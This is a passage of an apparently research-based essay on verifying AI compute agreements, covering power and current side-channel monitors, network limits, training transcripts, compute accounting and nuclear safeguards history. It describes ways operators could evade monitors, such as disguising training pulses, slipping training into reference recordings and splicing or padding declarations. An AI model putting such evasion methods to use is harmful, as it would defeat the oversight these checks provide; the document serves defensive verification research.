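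In simulations where the operator did not try to hide training, the detector identified it in at least 96 per cent of five-minute windows. It raised false alarms in 1 per cent of windows without a large training run, which would mean about three a day. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. A billing meter that records consumption every few minutes would be too slow.

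Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of disguising the pulse. The most effective hid training in up to 73 per cent of windows, but a day of monitoring still exposed 87 per cent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent. In a small experiment with real training, the same disguise required 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result. The need for extra compute is a useful deterrent if it also applies to large models.

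The researchers used only simulated power readings and had to build their own model of how inference uses power. Some legitimate inference, such as processing a large batch of documents, may also draw power in a regular pulse. A battery that smooths the site's demand could remove this pulse entirely, and an operator might install one just to please the grid company. Inspectors could respond by putting a meter between the battery and the chips. If the operator is allowed to run small training jobs, inspectors cannot tell from the pulse how big a job is.

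### Listening to a single chip

Power measurements taken closer to the chip show more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, then trained a program to classify them. It distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not encountered. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip was updating the model's weights, a step that depends on moving data to and from memory and uses less power than the calculations before it.

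Chips already report their own power use, but the operator's software reads those reports and could invent them or replay old ones. An inspector's own probe doesn't depend on that software, so to fool it the operator has to change the work itself. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. Their improved classifier caught three of the four disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, even when it had no examples of the disguise being tested. It caught the fourth in 48 to 88 per cent of samples, depending on the model, and adding a special rule raised this to at least 98 per cent.

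A classifier of this kind needs examples of forbidden work, and may miss disguises that nobody anticipated. The alternative is to train the monitor only on permitted work and have it flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this approach on an H200 in November.

The experiment used 23.4 hours of current recordings from 62 runs. The permitted work was idling and two stages of inference (processing a user's prompt and generating the reply). Kimpson fitted a statistical model to recordings of this work alone, which scored each five-second window by how unusual it looked. The threshold was the score that 5 per cent of windows exceeded in separate recordings of permitted work. The monitor raised an alarm when three out of five successive windows exceeded the threshold.

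The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways. Kimpson then ran it continuously over a day of recordings in which permitted inference alternated with hidden bursts of training lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The model detected all 188 bursts, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

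The false-alarm result is weaker than it sounds because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It generated replies for less than half an hour, and the test day included no separate recordings of prompt reading. The monitor raised no alarms while the chip was generating replies, but that period was too short to rule out a true rate of up to about six false alarms an hour. The disguises were also fixed in advance, so nobody was adjusting them to beat the monitor.

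An alarm means only that the work does not match the declaration. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time when the chip did undeclared calculations unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation.

### When the reference is wrong

The monitor's reliability depends on its reference, the recordings of permitted work. Accidentally leaving some permitted work out of the recordings can make the monitor useless, but inspectors would quickly notice. When Kimpson fitted the model and set the threshold using only recordings of reply generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle.

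Other mistakes can go unnoticed. When Kimpson left idling out of the model but included it in the recordings used to set the threshold, the threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes. The monitor also raised no alarms on permitted work, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

An operator could cause the same effect deliberately by running some training while inspectors recorded the reference. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows that set the threshold was enough to make the monitor miss one kind of hidden training. Near-real-time accounting at a reprocessing plant has a similar weakness.

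Inspectors can test a monitor by running known training jobs. This test would have exposed the monitor that had missed every episode, since it flagged only 0.17 per cent of ordinary training. But the monitor with 90 seconds of training in its reference would have passed, because it caught more than 99 per cent of ordinary training while missing hidden training. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the reference recordings and use test jobs that resemble the hidden work they are worried about. The recordings should also cover several days, because a monitor with a short reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same permitted work on other days.

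### From one chip to 100,000

Kimpson's experiment shows that a chip's current contains enough information to distinguish training from a short list of permitted jobs. It provides much weaker evidence about a working data centre, because it used one chip and an AI model with 168 million weights, whereas the largest models have a trillion or more. A commercial operator may also serve dozens of models to changing numbers of customers and update its software every week. Each new kind of work would need a new reference recording, and nobody has tested how the monitor performs as the list of permitted jobs grows.

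There is already some evidence that these methods do not transfer easily. Kimpson applied two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published to the new recordings, which were made on the same type of chip. One classified all the prompt reading as training. The other got most of the prompt reading right but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

False alarms would also multiply. One alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but at the same rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could investigate only when thousands of chips raised alarms together, since a large training run uses that many for weeks. This would work well if false alarms were independent, but a software update could set them off across the whole site at once.

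The once-a-second pulse should be easier to detect in a large cluster than on a single chip, which has no other chips to exchange results with. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that the pulse changed a single A100's power draw by only about 0.4 per cent, but they expect it to be far stronger when thousands of chips pause together. A site might therefore use a fast meter at the grid connection to look for large runs, and probes on a random sample of chips to check what kind of work they are doing. Researchers have yet to test this combination on a real cluster.

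### Taps and limits on the network

Chips that train a model together have to exchange a lot of data, which inspectors can measure as well as electricity. A network tap, a device that copies some or all of the data passing through a link, could in principle show exactly what the chips are working on.

The links between neighbouring chips are the most informative but the hardest to tap. Baker and colleagues explain that they carry terabytes a second through proprietary hardware, which manufacturers would have to redesign. Connections between servers are more accessible, but they carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap could keep only a sample. If the data is encrypted, the operator also has to provide the keys. Nobody has worked out how to reconstruct a whole job reliably from such samples.

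Taps could instead go on every link between the data centre and the outside world, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes. They are meant to stop an operator from getting the results of hidden training out, and would not detect the training directly. Keeping the results in requires strict limits on how much information ordinary traffic could conceal, and a separate way of finding secret transmitters.

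A simpler idea is to make the links between groups of chips too slow for large-scale training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would divide a data centre into "pods" of 128 H100s. Chips within a pod could communicate at full speed, but each pod's connection to everything else would be very slow.

They based their example on Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. In ordinary training, each pod works on its own share of the data and then sends out a correction for every weight. At two bytes each, the corrections take up 810 gigabytes, and the pod sends them every 6.2 seconds:

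810 gigabytes / 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second

For inference, a pod only has to receive questions and send answers. Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each takes at most 17 bits. A pod reading 40,000 tokens a second needs about 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times less than it needs for training.

Developers have found ways to train with less communication. Scher and Thiergart assume these methods could reduce the amount of data a hundredfold and let pods exchange it a hundred times less often. Training would then need 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which is enough for inference but only about a hundredth of what this training would need.

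| Use of a 128-chip pod | Data rate needed in each direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes per second |
| Training with much less communication | 13.1 megabytes per second |
| Proposed limit | 125 kilobytes per second |
| Text inference | Up to 85 kilobytes per second |

This method requires no access to code, and inspectors can check the cables by eye. Scher and Thiergart think developers could have it ready in under two years. But loading the model through such a slow link would take 75 days, so operators would need supervised periods of faster access, perhaps every 48 hours. Images and video might not fit within the limit.

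The limit also does not prevent training inside a pod. At 40 per cent utilisation, 128 H100s would take about 62 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations but only about 226 days to perform 10<sup>24</sup>, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow in their draft agreement. For a threshold that low, the pods would have to be smaller or inspectors would have to monitor them in other ways. Scher and Thiergart add that developers may come to use most of their compute to generate training data, which is inference and could continue at full speed.

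### A meter both sides can trust

An operator will worry that an inspector's meter contains a hidden microphone or a means of sabotage, and the inspector will worry that the operator has tampered with it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, public design and use it everywhere. The operator could watch the factory make the meters, scan each one before installation and take a random sample apart. The meters would have no internet connection. Inspectors would read the logs on site while the operator's staff watched, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear plants, so the operator would know what information was leaving.

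Each meter would sit in a sealed case that shows any attempt to open it, perhaps monitored by a camera. A site with 100,000 chips in eight-chip servers would need 12,500 server meters. Inspectors could check a random sample of the seals at each visit, as they would with the chips.

Electricity can bypass a meter even when its seal is intact. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. Inspectors could compare the meter readings with the capacity of the cooling system and the heat leaving the building, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat.

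The parties would also need a rule for broken meters. They could treat any hour without a valid reading as an hour of full use, which would give the operator a strong reason to keep the meters working. An operator whose meter failed by accident would have to use other records to account for the missing hours.

Most of these devices do not yet exist in a form that both sides have tested. Scher and colleagues would therefore start by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, and reduce the number of inspections as tamper-resistant mechanisms became available. For at least the first few years, this would be much closer to the open-ended inspection West Germany feared than to reading the gas meter without entering the flat.

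## Reconciling training runs with metered use

Meter readings are only one side of an account. The other side is the operator's list of jobs, with evidence that the chips really ran them. Comparing the two gives the compute counterpart of the nuclear material balance:

unaccounted-for compute = metered chip-hours − chip-hours explained by verified declared workloads − verified idle time

The metered figure counts every hour a chip is installed, whether or not it is in use, so inspectors have to subtract idle time separately. For example, a data centre with 100,000 H100s installed throughout a 30-day accounting period would report 72 million chip-hours, including any idle time.

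| Entry | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Metered total | 72.0 |
| Declared training run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, at 50% utilisation | −27.8 |
| Answering customers | −30.0 |
| Smaller experiments | −8.0 |
| Idle chips | −5.0 |
| Unaccounted for | 1.2 |

The missing 1.2 million chip-hours are 1.7 per cent of the total. Jobs that crashed before anyone logged them may have used these hours, or the operator may have used them for a job it wanted to hide. At 40 per cent utilisation they could supply 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, more than the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow for any training run.

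Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could respond to an ambiguous result like this by first asking for an explanation, then checking more of the site's chips and jobs. In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation.

Subtracting declared use from metered use is trivial, but it is hard to determine how many chip-hours a declared job accounts for. That number depends on how large the job was, whether the chips actually ran it and how efficiently they worked.

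### The size of a training run

For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights for every token, a simple rule gives the size of a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model's parameters are essentially its weights. To predict the next token, the computer performs two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards through the model to find how to adjust each weight, which takes about four more operations per weight.

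OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, almost exactly the 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> listed in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). A dense model with a trillion parameters would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

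Many large models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only part of the model. The rule should count only the parameters in that part. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, an operator who declared it as dense (using every parameter for every token) would get credit for ten times the computation actually done.

Reinforcement learning needs its own entry in the declaration. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, because it requires only the forward calculation. If a developer generates ten attempts at a task and trains on one of them, generating the attempts takes about 20 operations per parameter for every six used for training. A declaration that listed only the training data would leave most of that compute unexplained.

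An operator can understate a training run to keep it below a legal threshold, but this leaves some metered chip-hours unexplained. Overstating the run explains more chip-hours and could hide other work, but it brings the declared run closer to the threshold. Work with no limit, such as answering customers, lacks this protection, so an operator can overstate it freely unless inspectors check.

### Shavit's training transcripts

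Shavit proposed the first detailed scheme for checking declared runs against the chips that performed them. At random moments, software built into each chip would save a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory and record a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the copy. The operator would keep a "training transcript" with the data, settings and intermediate weights of every run.

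Inspectors would visit randomly chosen chips, read the weight hashes and ask for a transcript of the training that led to each one. Because the weights depend on all the training so far, it should be very hard to invent an innocent training history that produces the same weights. To keep its methods private, the operator would give the inspectors hashed transcripts, and the two sides would check them together using a secure procedure.

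Large runs leave traces on so many chips that inspectors would need to check very few of them. Shavit assumed that each chip saved a copy of the model's weights every ten days on average, and that inspectors wanted a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end.

| Size of run, in operations | Visits a year if the operator owns 100,000 H100s | Visits a year if it owns 10 million |
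|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 60 | 6,020 |

The guarantee applies only to runs that reach twice the threshold, because a copy saved before a run crosses the threshold proves nothing.

Shavit estimated that detecting a training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations anywhere in the world would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumed a world stock equal to 30 million H100s. The actual stock passed 15 million in January 2026 and was growing about 2.6-fold a year, so it has probably reached 30 million. After another year of growth at that rate, about 600 inspectors would be needed.

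The scheme needs chips that can save these copies reliably, which Scher and Thiergart judged to be one to five years away. It also would not cover all chips. Shavit would exempt some from the logging because a chip cannot easily distinguish training from a simulation.

### Rerunning a sample

Checking a transcript by repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the run itself. Later work has therefore focused on re-executing small samples. During training, the operator regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and of the other numbers the program needs to continue. An inspector can start from one checkpoint, repeat the declared steps with the declared data and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

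An operator who knew which part of a run the inspector would repeat could falsify all the others, so the records must be fixed before that part is chosen. *SciCheck* (2026) divides a run into short segments and records a hash for the checkpoints of each pass through the data. A random draw, based on a number nobody could have known earlier, then selects the segments to repeat, after which the operator can delete the rest. *OVIG* (2026) also has the trainer commit to checkpoints before the draw, and it fixes the schedule of training data in advance so auditors know what each step should have used.

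Suppose an operator divides a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations into 10,000 segments, and inspectors repeat 100 of them. If 3 per cent of the segments are false, the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false segment. Repeating 100 segments takes 1 per cent of the run's compute, or about 690,000 H100-hours, which is 29 days on 1,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this in a data centre that both sides trust.

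Storage is a smaller expense. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, saved 10,000 times, take up 20 petabytes. At $90 for a two-terabyte drive, that storage would cost $900,000, compared with about $140 million for the run. Saving the other numbers in each checkpoint would multiply that several times, but storage would still be a small part of the cost.

Even an honest repetition of a training segment may not reproduce the declared weights exactly. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which can vary between attempts. *SciCheck* therefore measures how far the repeated segment ends from the declared weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. The inspectors have to allow enough difference to account for rounding, but not so much that a forgery would pass.

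### Forged and padded declarations

Random sampling works badly against an operator who splices the records of two different runs and presents them as one, because only the join is false. If the join falls in one segment out of 10,000, a random sample of 100 segments has a 1 per cent chance of including it. Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as checking for a sudden jump in the weights.

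Such tests draw heavily on *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), the direct successor to Shavit's paper. In its scheme, the operator commits in advance to a random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training. This prevents the operator from searching for a convenient starting point or data order. The scheme also uses the fact that a model tends to fit recently seen data unusually well. If a checkpoint shows no sign of this for the batch it was supposedly just trained on, the record is suspect. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught every attack then known from earlier research on proving that a training run took place.

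An operator could also write misleading code. A program might claim to train a model while actually copying finished weights out of a file disguised as training data, and an inspector who ran it would get the declared result every time. Baker and colleagues would require the code for each step to have the form

*W*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *W*<sub>*i*</sub> + *u*(*g*<sub>1</sub>, …, *g*<sub>*i*</sub>)

*W* stands for the weights, and each *g* is a gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the model's error. The update rule *u* would have to be short, perhaps under 10,000 characters of code, to leave little room to hide a copying program. Inspectors could recalculate the gradients independently and concentrate on the remaining code.

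These defences suit pretraining better than reinforcement learning, where the model generates data during training, so nobody can fix the order of that data in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the method of generating the data doesn't help a forger, but do not report testing this. The gap is serious because so much of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning.

An operator may only want to exaggerate how much work its chips did, so it can use some of them for something else. It could declare the same job twice, or add calculations to the declared code that the chips never performed. It could also answer customers with a model whose replies are predictable enough to produce with less computation. Inspectors could search for duplicates and check the intermediate results of a sample of replies. Baker and colleagues consider the added calculations the hardest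 of these to detect.

The balance provides some protection, because a convincing forgery may take a lot of compute, which also has to appear in the accounts. But the known defences are practical tests that researchers have tried on a limited range of cases, and a new attack could defeat them.

### Three ways to credit a job

After inspectors confirm how many operations a job used, they still have to compare that number with the meter reading. They can calculate the number from the model and data, or count operations while rerunning a sample. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to make the comparison.

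| Option | How inspectors measure total use | How much a verified job explains |
|---|---|---|
| A | Count the chip-hours in use | Its operations, divided by peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation |
| B | Estimate operations from power and other physical readings | Its operations × an allowance for repeated calculations |
| C | Count the chip-hours in use | The hours whose physical signature matches the job |

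Option A needs only simple meters, but its accuracy depends on the utilisation inspectors assume. A verified run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on H100s illustrates this.

| Inspectors assume | Operator achieves | Chip-hours credited | Chip-hours used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 69.4 million | 55.6 million | 13.9 million free for other work |
| 50% | 50% | 55.6 million | 55.6 million | The account balances |
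| 50% | 40% | 55.6 million | 69.4 million | An honest operator cannot explain 13.9 million |

If inspectors assume 40 per cent utilisation and the operator achieves 50, a fifth of the credited chip-hours are left unused. The operator could use them for another 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations without making a false entry in the declaration.

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume high utilisation, close to the best achieved on similar work. An honest but less efficient operator would then fail the test, so they suggest giving it technical help to reach the standard. Rivals may be reluctant to teach each other to use chips better, though Baker and colleagues point out that the possible gain is limited.

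Option B avoids assuming a utilisation, but it has to allow for operations that chips repeat. In training, the backward calculation uses intermediate results from the forward one. Storing them uses scarce memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them. If a program repeats the entire forward calculation, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six.

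If an inspector allows for that much repetition, an operator who repeats nothing can use a quarter of the credited operations for undeclared work. The agreement could forbid repetition, but that would make training substantially less efficient. Inference doesn't have this problem because it normally repeats nothing. Option B also requires a good estimate of the number of operations from a power reading, which is difficult when the energy per operation varies so much.

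Even a good estimate can fit more than one explanation. Baker and colleagues give a simplified example with two servers. In a given period, the first can do 100 operations of job X or 200 of job Y, and the second can do 200 of X or 100 of Y. An operator could claim to have run X on the first and Y on the second while really doing the reverse, which would cover both declared jobs and keep half the work secret. Inspectors could prevent this by requiring the operator to run each job on the server that does it best.

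Under option C, inspectors look for a job's characteristic pattern in measurements such as power or network traffic, and credit the hours that match. This requires no assumption about utilisation unless the operator can fit the job into fewer hours without changing its pattern. Inspectors could combine it with option A, since a new method that raised utilisation might also change the pattern. Options A and B conflict for training, because A requires assuming the highest possible utilisation, while B requires the cautious assumption that chips repeat no work.

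### Verified compute allocation disclosures

These methods would take years to build and test. The AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how AI may develop, proposes starting with company records and an auditor. Lifland (2026) made the case in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* on 10 November, and Larsen and Dean described the procedure a week later.

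Lifland argues that VCAD would help even with rules that do not mention compute. For example, a government might require a company to wait before using a new model for its own research, and the company could evade that rule by running the model on unmonitored chips. An auditor therefore has to establish both that the visible compute was used as the company says and that the company has no other compute.

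First, a company would log every job in a database, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs it would add the code, the datasets and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference it would record the model, the number of tokens and whether anyone later used the results for training. It would also keep the conversation, unless it had agreed with the customer not to store it.

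The company would then convert the hours to H100-equivalents and classify each job by whether it helped make AI more capable. AI systems would do some of the classification and people the rest. The company would separately estimate idle compute, such as spare chips, chips under repair and new racks not yet in service. Larsen and Dean give an example of the result, shown here with the hours it would represent for 100,000 H100s over two weeks.

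| Use | Share | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 21.5 |
| Serving customers | 19% | 6.4 |
| Answers to customers that the company later trains on | 2% | 0.7 |
| Automatic checks for misuse | 4% | 1.3 |
| Other research and development | 4% | 1.3 |
| Idle | 7% | 2.4 |

The company would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects not classed as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute was really capabilities work, 30 draws would have about a 96 per cent chance of including some of it, though someone would still have to recognise it from the description.

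An independent auditor would verify the disclosure. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish it where a false statement has consequences. They would start with the safety frameworks that large developers publish under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and later move to financial reports or a dedicated regulation. They hope the threat of liability would make chief executives check their companies more carefully.

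A financial audit has the same structure and the same weakness, since the company writes the records. Larsen and Dean list deception by executives and conspiracies hidden from the leadership. They worry most about a company buying research compute elsewhere or labelling capabilities work as something else, because staff could drift into either without telling an explicit lie. Independent meters would help confirm the total and the idle hours but would not show what a research job was for.

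### What a 6 per cent error would allow

Larsen and Dean do not think their basic procedure could verify a real slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies much stronger reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could reduce the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure. The figure is a judgement about a system nobody has built, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

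If the error is 6 per cent of all compute, a company with 100,000 H100s could misreport the work of 6,000 of them. Over a year, at 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would perform

6,000 × 8,760 hours × 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per hour ≈ 7.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

This is about three quarters of a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The same chips could complete a run of 10<sup>25</sup> in 48 days, or a run of 10<sup>24</sup> in less than five. At a company with a million H100s, a 6 per cent error would amount to 7.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations a year. Like the annual balance at a large reprocessing plant, such an account is too imprecise to be used to enforce a fixed limit.

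VCAD would instead cap capabilities research at 15 per cent of a company's compute. With a measurement error of six percentage points, a company that appeared to be at the cap could be using 21 per cent, or 1.4 times the permitted amount. The effect on progress depends on how strongly research relies on compute. In Tadepalli's model, that increase makes progress about 16 per cent faster if labour stays the same.

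Another estimate, from *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), is that a tenfold cut in research compute would slow an intelligence explosion about sixfold (80 per cent range 3.5 to 8). If the same relationship holds for smaller changes, a company that exceeded the cap by six percentage points would progress about 30 per cent faster than its rivals expected (range roughly 20 to 36 per cent). The company would gain a worthwhile advantage by cheating, but most of the slowdown would remain. A 6 per cent error is therefore much less damaging to a cap on research than to a threshold for training runs.

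### Safety research and capabilities research

The error estimate assumes that the auditor and the company agree on what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean define it as work with any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes AI safer. Their central examples are experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and the company's own use of AI for these purposes. They admit there are many edge cases.

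A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents, but it will probably also make the model better at its job. A tool for finding out why a model makes a mistake could help an engineer fix it. Under a narrow definition, a company could continue much of its ordinary research by describing it as safety work. The broad definition that Larsen and Dean prefer would force honest safety researchers to compete for the capped compute with colleagues who train the next model.

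Larsen and Dean think the exact boundary matters little if work outside the cap cannot produce large gains in capability. This seems right as a test, but an auditor would often have to apply it before anyone knew the result of an experiment. Physical measurements don't help, since the same code can be used for work on either side of the boundary. The auditor has to understand the research, so this part of the account depends on expert judgement and access to the researchers' work.

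The line between serving customers and doing research for the company can also be unclear. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company that has slowed down, 51 per cent of compute goes to serving customers and 19 per cent to capabilities research. If a tenth of the customer work were really research for the company, the share for capabilities research would rise by about five percentage points. Lifland notes that an auditor must make sure a publicly available model isn't doing research that the company then uses. This is harder to check when the company does not keep customers' conversations.

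### Starting with inference

Some researchers would avoid much of this classification by allowing no training at all on monitored chips for a time. Inspectors would then only have to verify that the chips were running permitted models. This is easier than verifying training because the weights stay the same and an inspector can repeat one reply without reconstructing months of earlier work. Baker and colleagues describe ways to make the repetition exact, such as recording the random seeds, replaying whole batches of requests and using whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of addition normally doesn't affect the result.

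*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement, recommends verifying inference first and training later. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that relies on repeated calculations and cross-checks until cryptographic proofs become practical. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports advances towards such proofs. In an online discussion of the system overview, a commenter who seems to be its author also favours starting with inference, and suggests auditing finished models until inspectors can verify training.

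*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that crude measures may be enough at first. One is to erase the chips' memory every few minutes, before an operator can copy a new checkpoint to the machines that serve customers. Over a link limited to 125 kilobytes per second, as Scher and Thiergart propose, only 75 megabytes could leave in ten minutes, while a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes. Another is to recalculate replies closely enough that an operator could hide almost no training data in them. The essay's guess is that developers would need at least a year to find ways around such measures, unless AI greatly accelerated their research. Governments could use that time to develop better measures.

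In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warned on 1 December against putting most technical and political effort into this approach. She does not consider it useless and accepts that verifying training is arguably more demanding. But training verification would allow some training to continue under agreed restrictions, whereas inference-only checks could support a global pause.

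Which checks to develop first depends on the agreement. For a complete halt to training, inference checks are the obvious priority. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, points out that the tools are not ready, so a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Even imperfect inference checks would let some of them reopen. But they could not verify a 15 per cent cap on capabilities research, because the cap permits some training, and much of the research it limits is itself inference, such as generating training data. A pause might also have to end gradually, or make exceptions for small runs that repair a dangerous fault in a model. Governments that had developed only inference checks could keep chatbots running, but would have no good way to permit a small training run while ruling out a larger one.

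## Undeclared chips and hidden data centres

Meters and training records cover only the chips that inspectors know about. An operator who cannot hide a training run at a declared data centre may try to run it at an undeclared one. In 1991, nuclear inspectors learned how much a country could hide even when its declared accounts balanced, and the IAEA spent more than a decade changing its methods in response.

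### Iraq's second programme

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared research sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had also been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that part of it was close to the sites under safeguards.

Accounting at the declared sites could have shown whether Iraq had taken fuel from its research reactors, because inspectors would have found fewer assemblies than the books listed. It could not have shown that Iraq was enriching other, undeclared uranium. That uranium was in neither the books nor the physical inventory, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) would have been zero no matter how much Iraq had.

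Bytchkov and Carlson describe the gap as the difference between correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if its contents are true, and complete if it includes everything the state had to declare. Before 1991, inspectors mainly checked correctness. They reached a conclusion for each material balance area, and the IAEA's annual statement covered only the material that states had placed under safeguards.

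Experts disagreed about whether INFCIRC/153 already allowed the IAEA to look beyond what a state had declared. After Israel bombed an Iraqi research reactor in 1981, Americans who had recently worked as IAEA inspectors said publicly that they could examine only what Iraq had declared. Yet the model agreement gives the IAEA the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. Both sides had a point, because the agreement's purpose covered the whole country but its routine access rules limited inspectors to the strategic points. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed a reason to suspect a particular place, and routine visits rarely provided one.

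In 1992 the IAEA's board reaffirmed that the agreement covered undeclared material, so the agency had already had the legal right to look for such material for 20 years. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, it had lacked the political support and the money to search for secret plants.

### North Korea and South Africa

North Korea reported in its first declaration, in 1992, that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Inspectors took samples at its nuclear site, and the laboratory results indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. The evidence came from the plutonium's age. One plutonium isotope slowly decays into americium, so the proportion of americium shows how long ago someone purified the material.

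IAEA inspectors had access to North Korea's declared plants, and the samples they took there gave evidence of undeclared production. In 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two places that might hold waste from that production. North Korea refused, and the IAEA referred the matter to the UN Security Council. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that the United States could almost certainly not have visited the plants that the inspectors sampled.

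South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991, so inspectors had to establish whether it had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made. They used old operating records to work out how much its enrichment plant had produced, and compared the result with the declared stock. This worked largely because the South African government wanted to be believed, and opened records and buildings that the standard agreement did not cover.

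### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA began a reform effort in 1993, and in 1997 its board approved the model Additional Protocol, which states can adopt in addition to their safeguards agreements. The protocol and related reforms gave inspectors several new kinds of evidence. Most have a plausible equivalent for AI, listed in the right-hand column, and Baker and colleagues discuss many of these equivalents.

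| Evidence | What nuclear inspectors gained | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wider declarations | Uranium mines, research without nuclear material, makers of enrichment equipment, all buildings on a nuclear site | Chip production, data centre designs, sales of cooling and power equipment |
| More access | Short-notice visits beyond the strategic points | Visits to suspected data centres and to unlisted rooms at declared ones |
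| Environmental samples | Swabs that pick up traces of uranium and plutonium | None |
| Outside information | Satellite images, trade data, scientific papers | Satellite images, electricity records, news reports, social media |

The IAEA also changed how it weighs the evidence. Under the State-level concept, a term it has used since 2004, it considers a country's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole instead of judging each plant separately. Its analysts work out how the country could obtain material for a bomb, then decide what to check along each route. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) lists three aims for states with comprehensive agreements: detecting diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Accounting remains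 central to the system, and the IAEA accepts that it cannot give absolute assurance.

Some governments questioned the concept at a board meeting in 2013, and the IAEA held six technical meetings to answer them. It explained that the concept gave inspectors no new legal rights, and that the protocol's wider access applied only in states that had accepted the protocol.

The nuclear system kept strategic points for routine accounting but gave inspectors access beyond them. An AI agreement that copied only the 1972 rules would have the same gap that let Iraq's programme go undetected. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that finding undeclared plants probably mattered more than small improvements to the accounts at declared ones, but warned that if those accounts became too weak, diverting material from declared plants would look attractive again.

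### What a hidden data centre gives away

The case for tracking compute assumes that large clusters are hard to hide. The United Nations brief, for example, lists detectability among the main technical arguments for tracking. A secret data centre is easier to find than a secret enrichment plant in some ways and harder in others.

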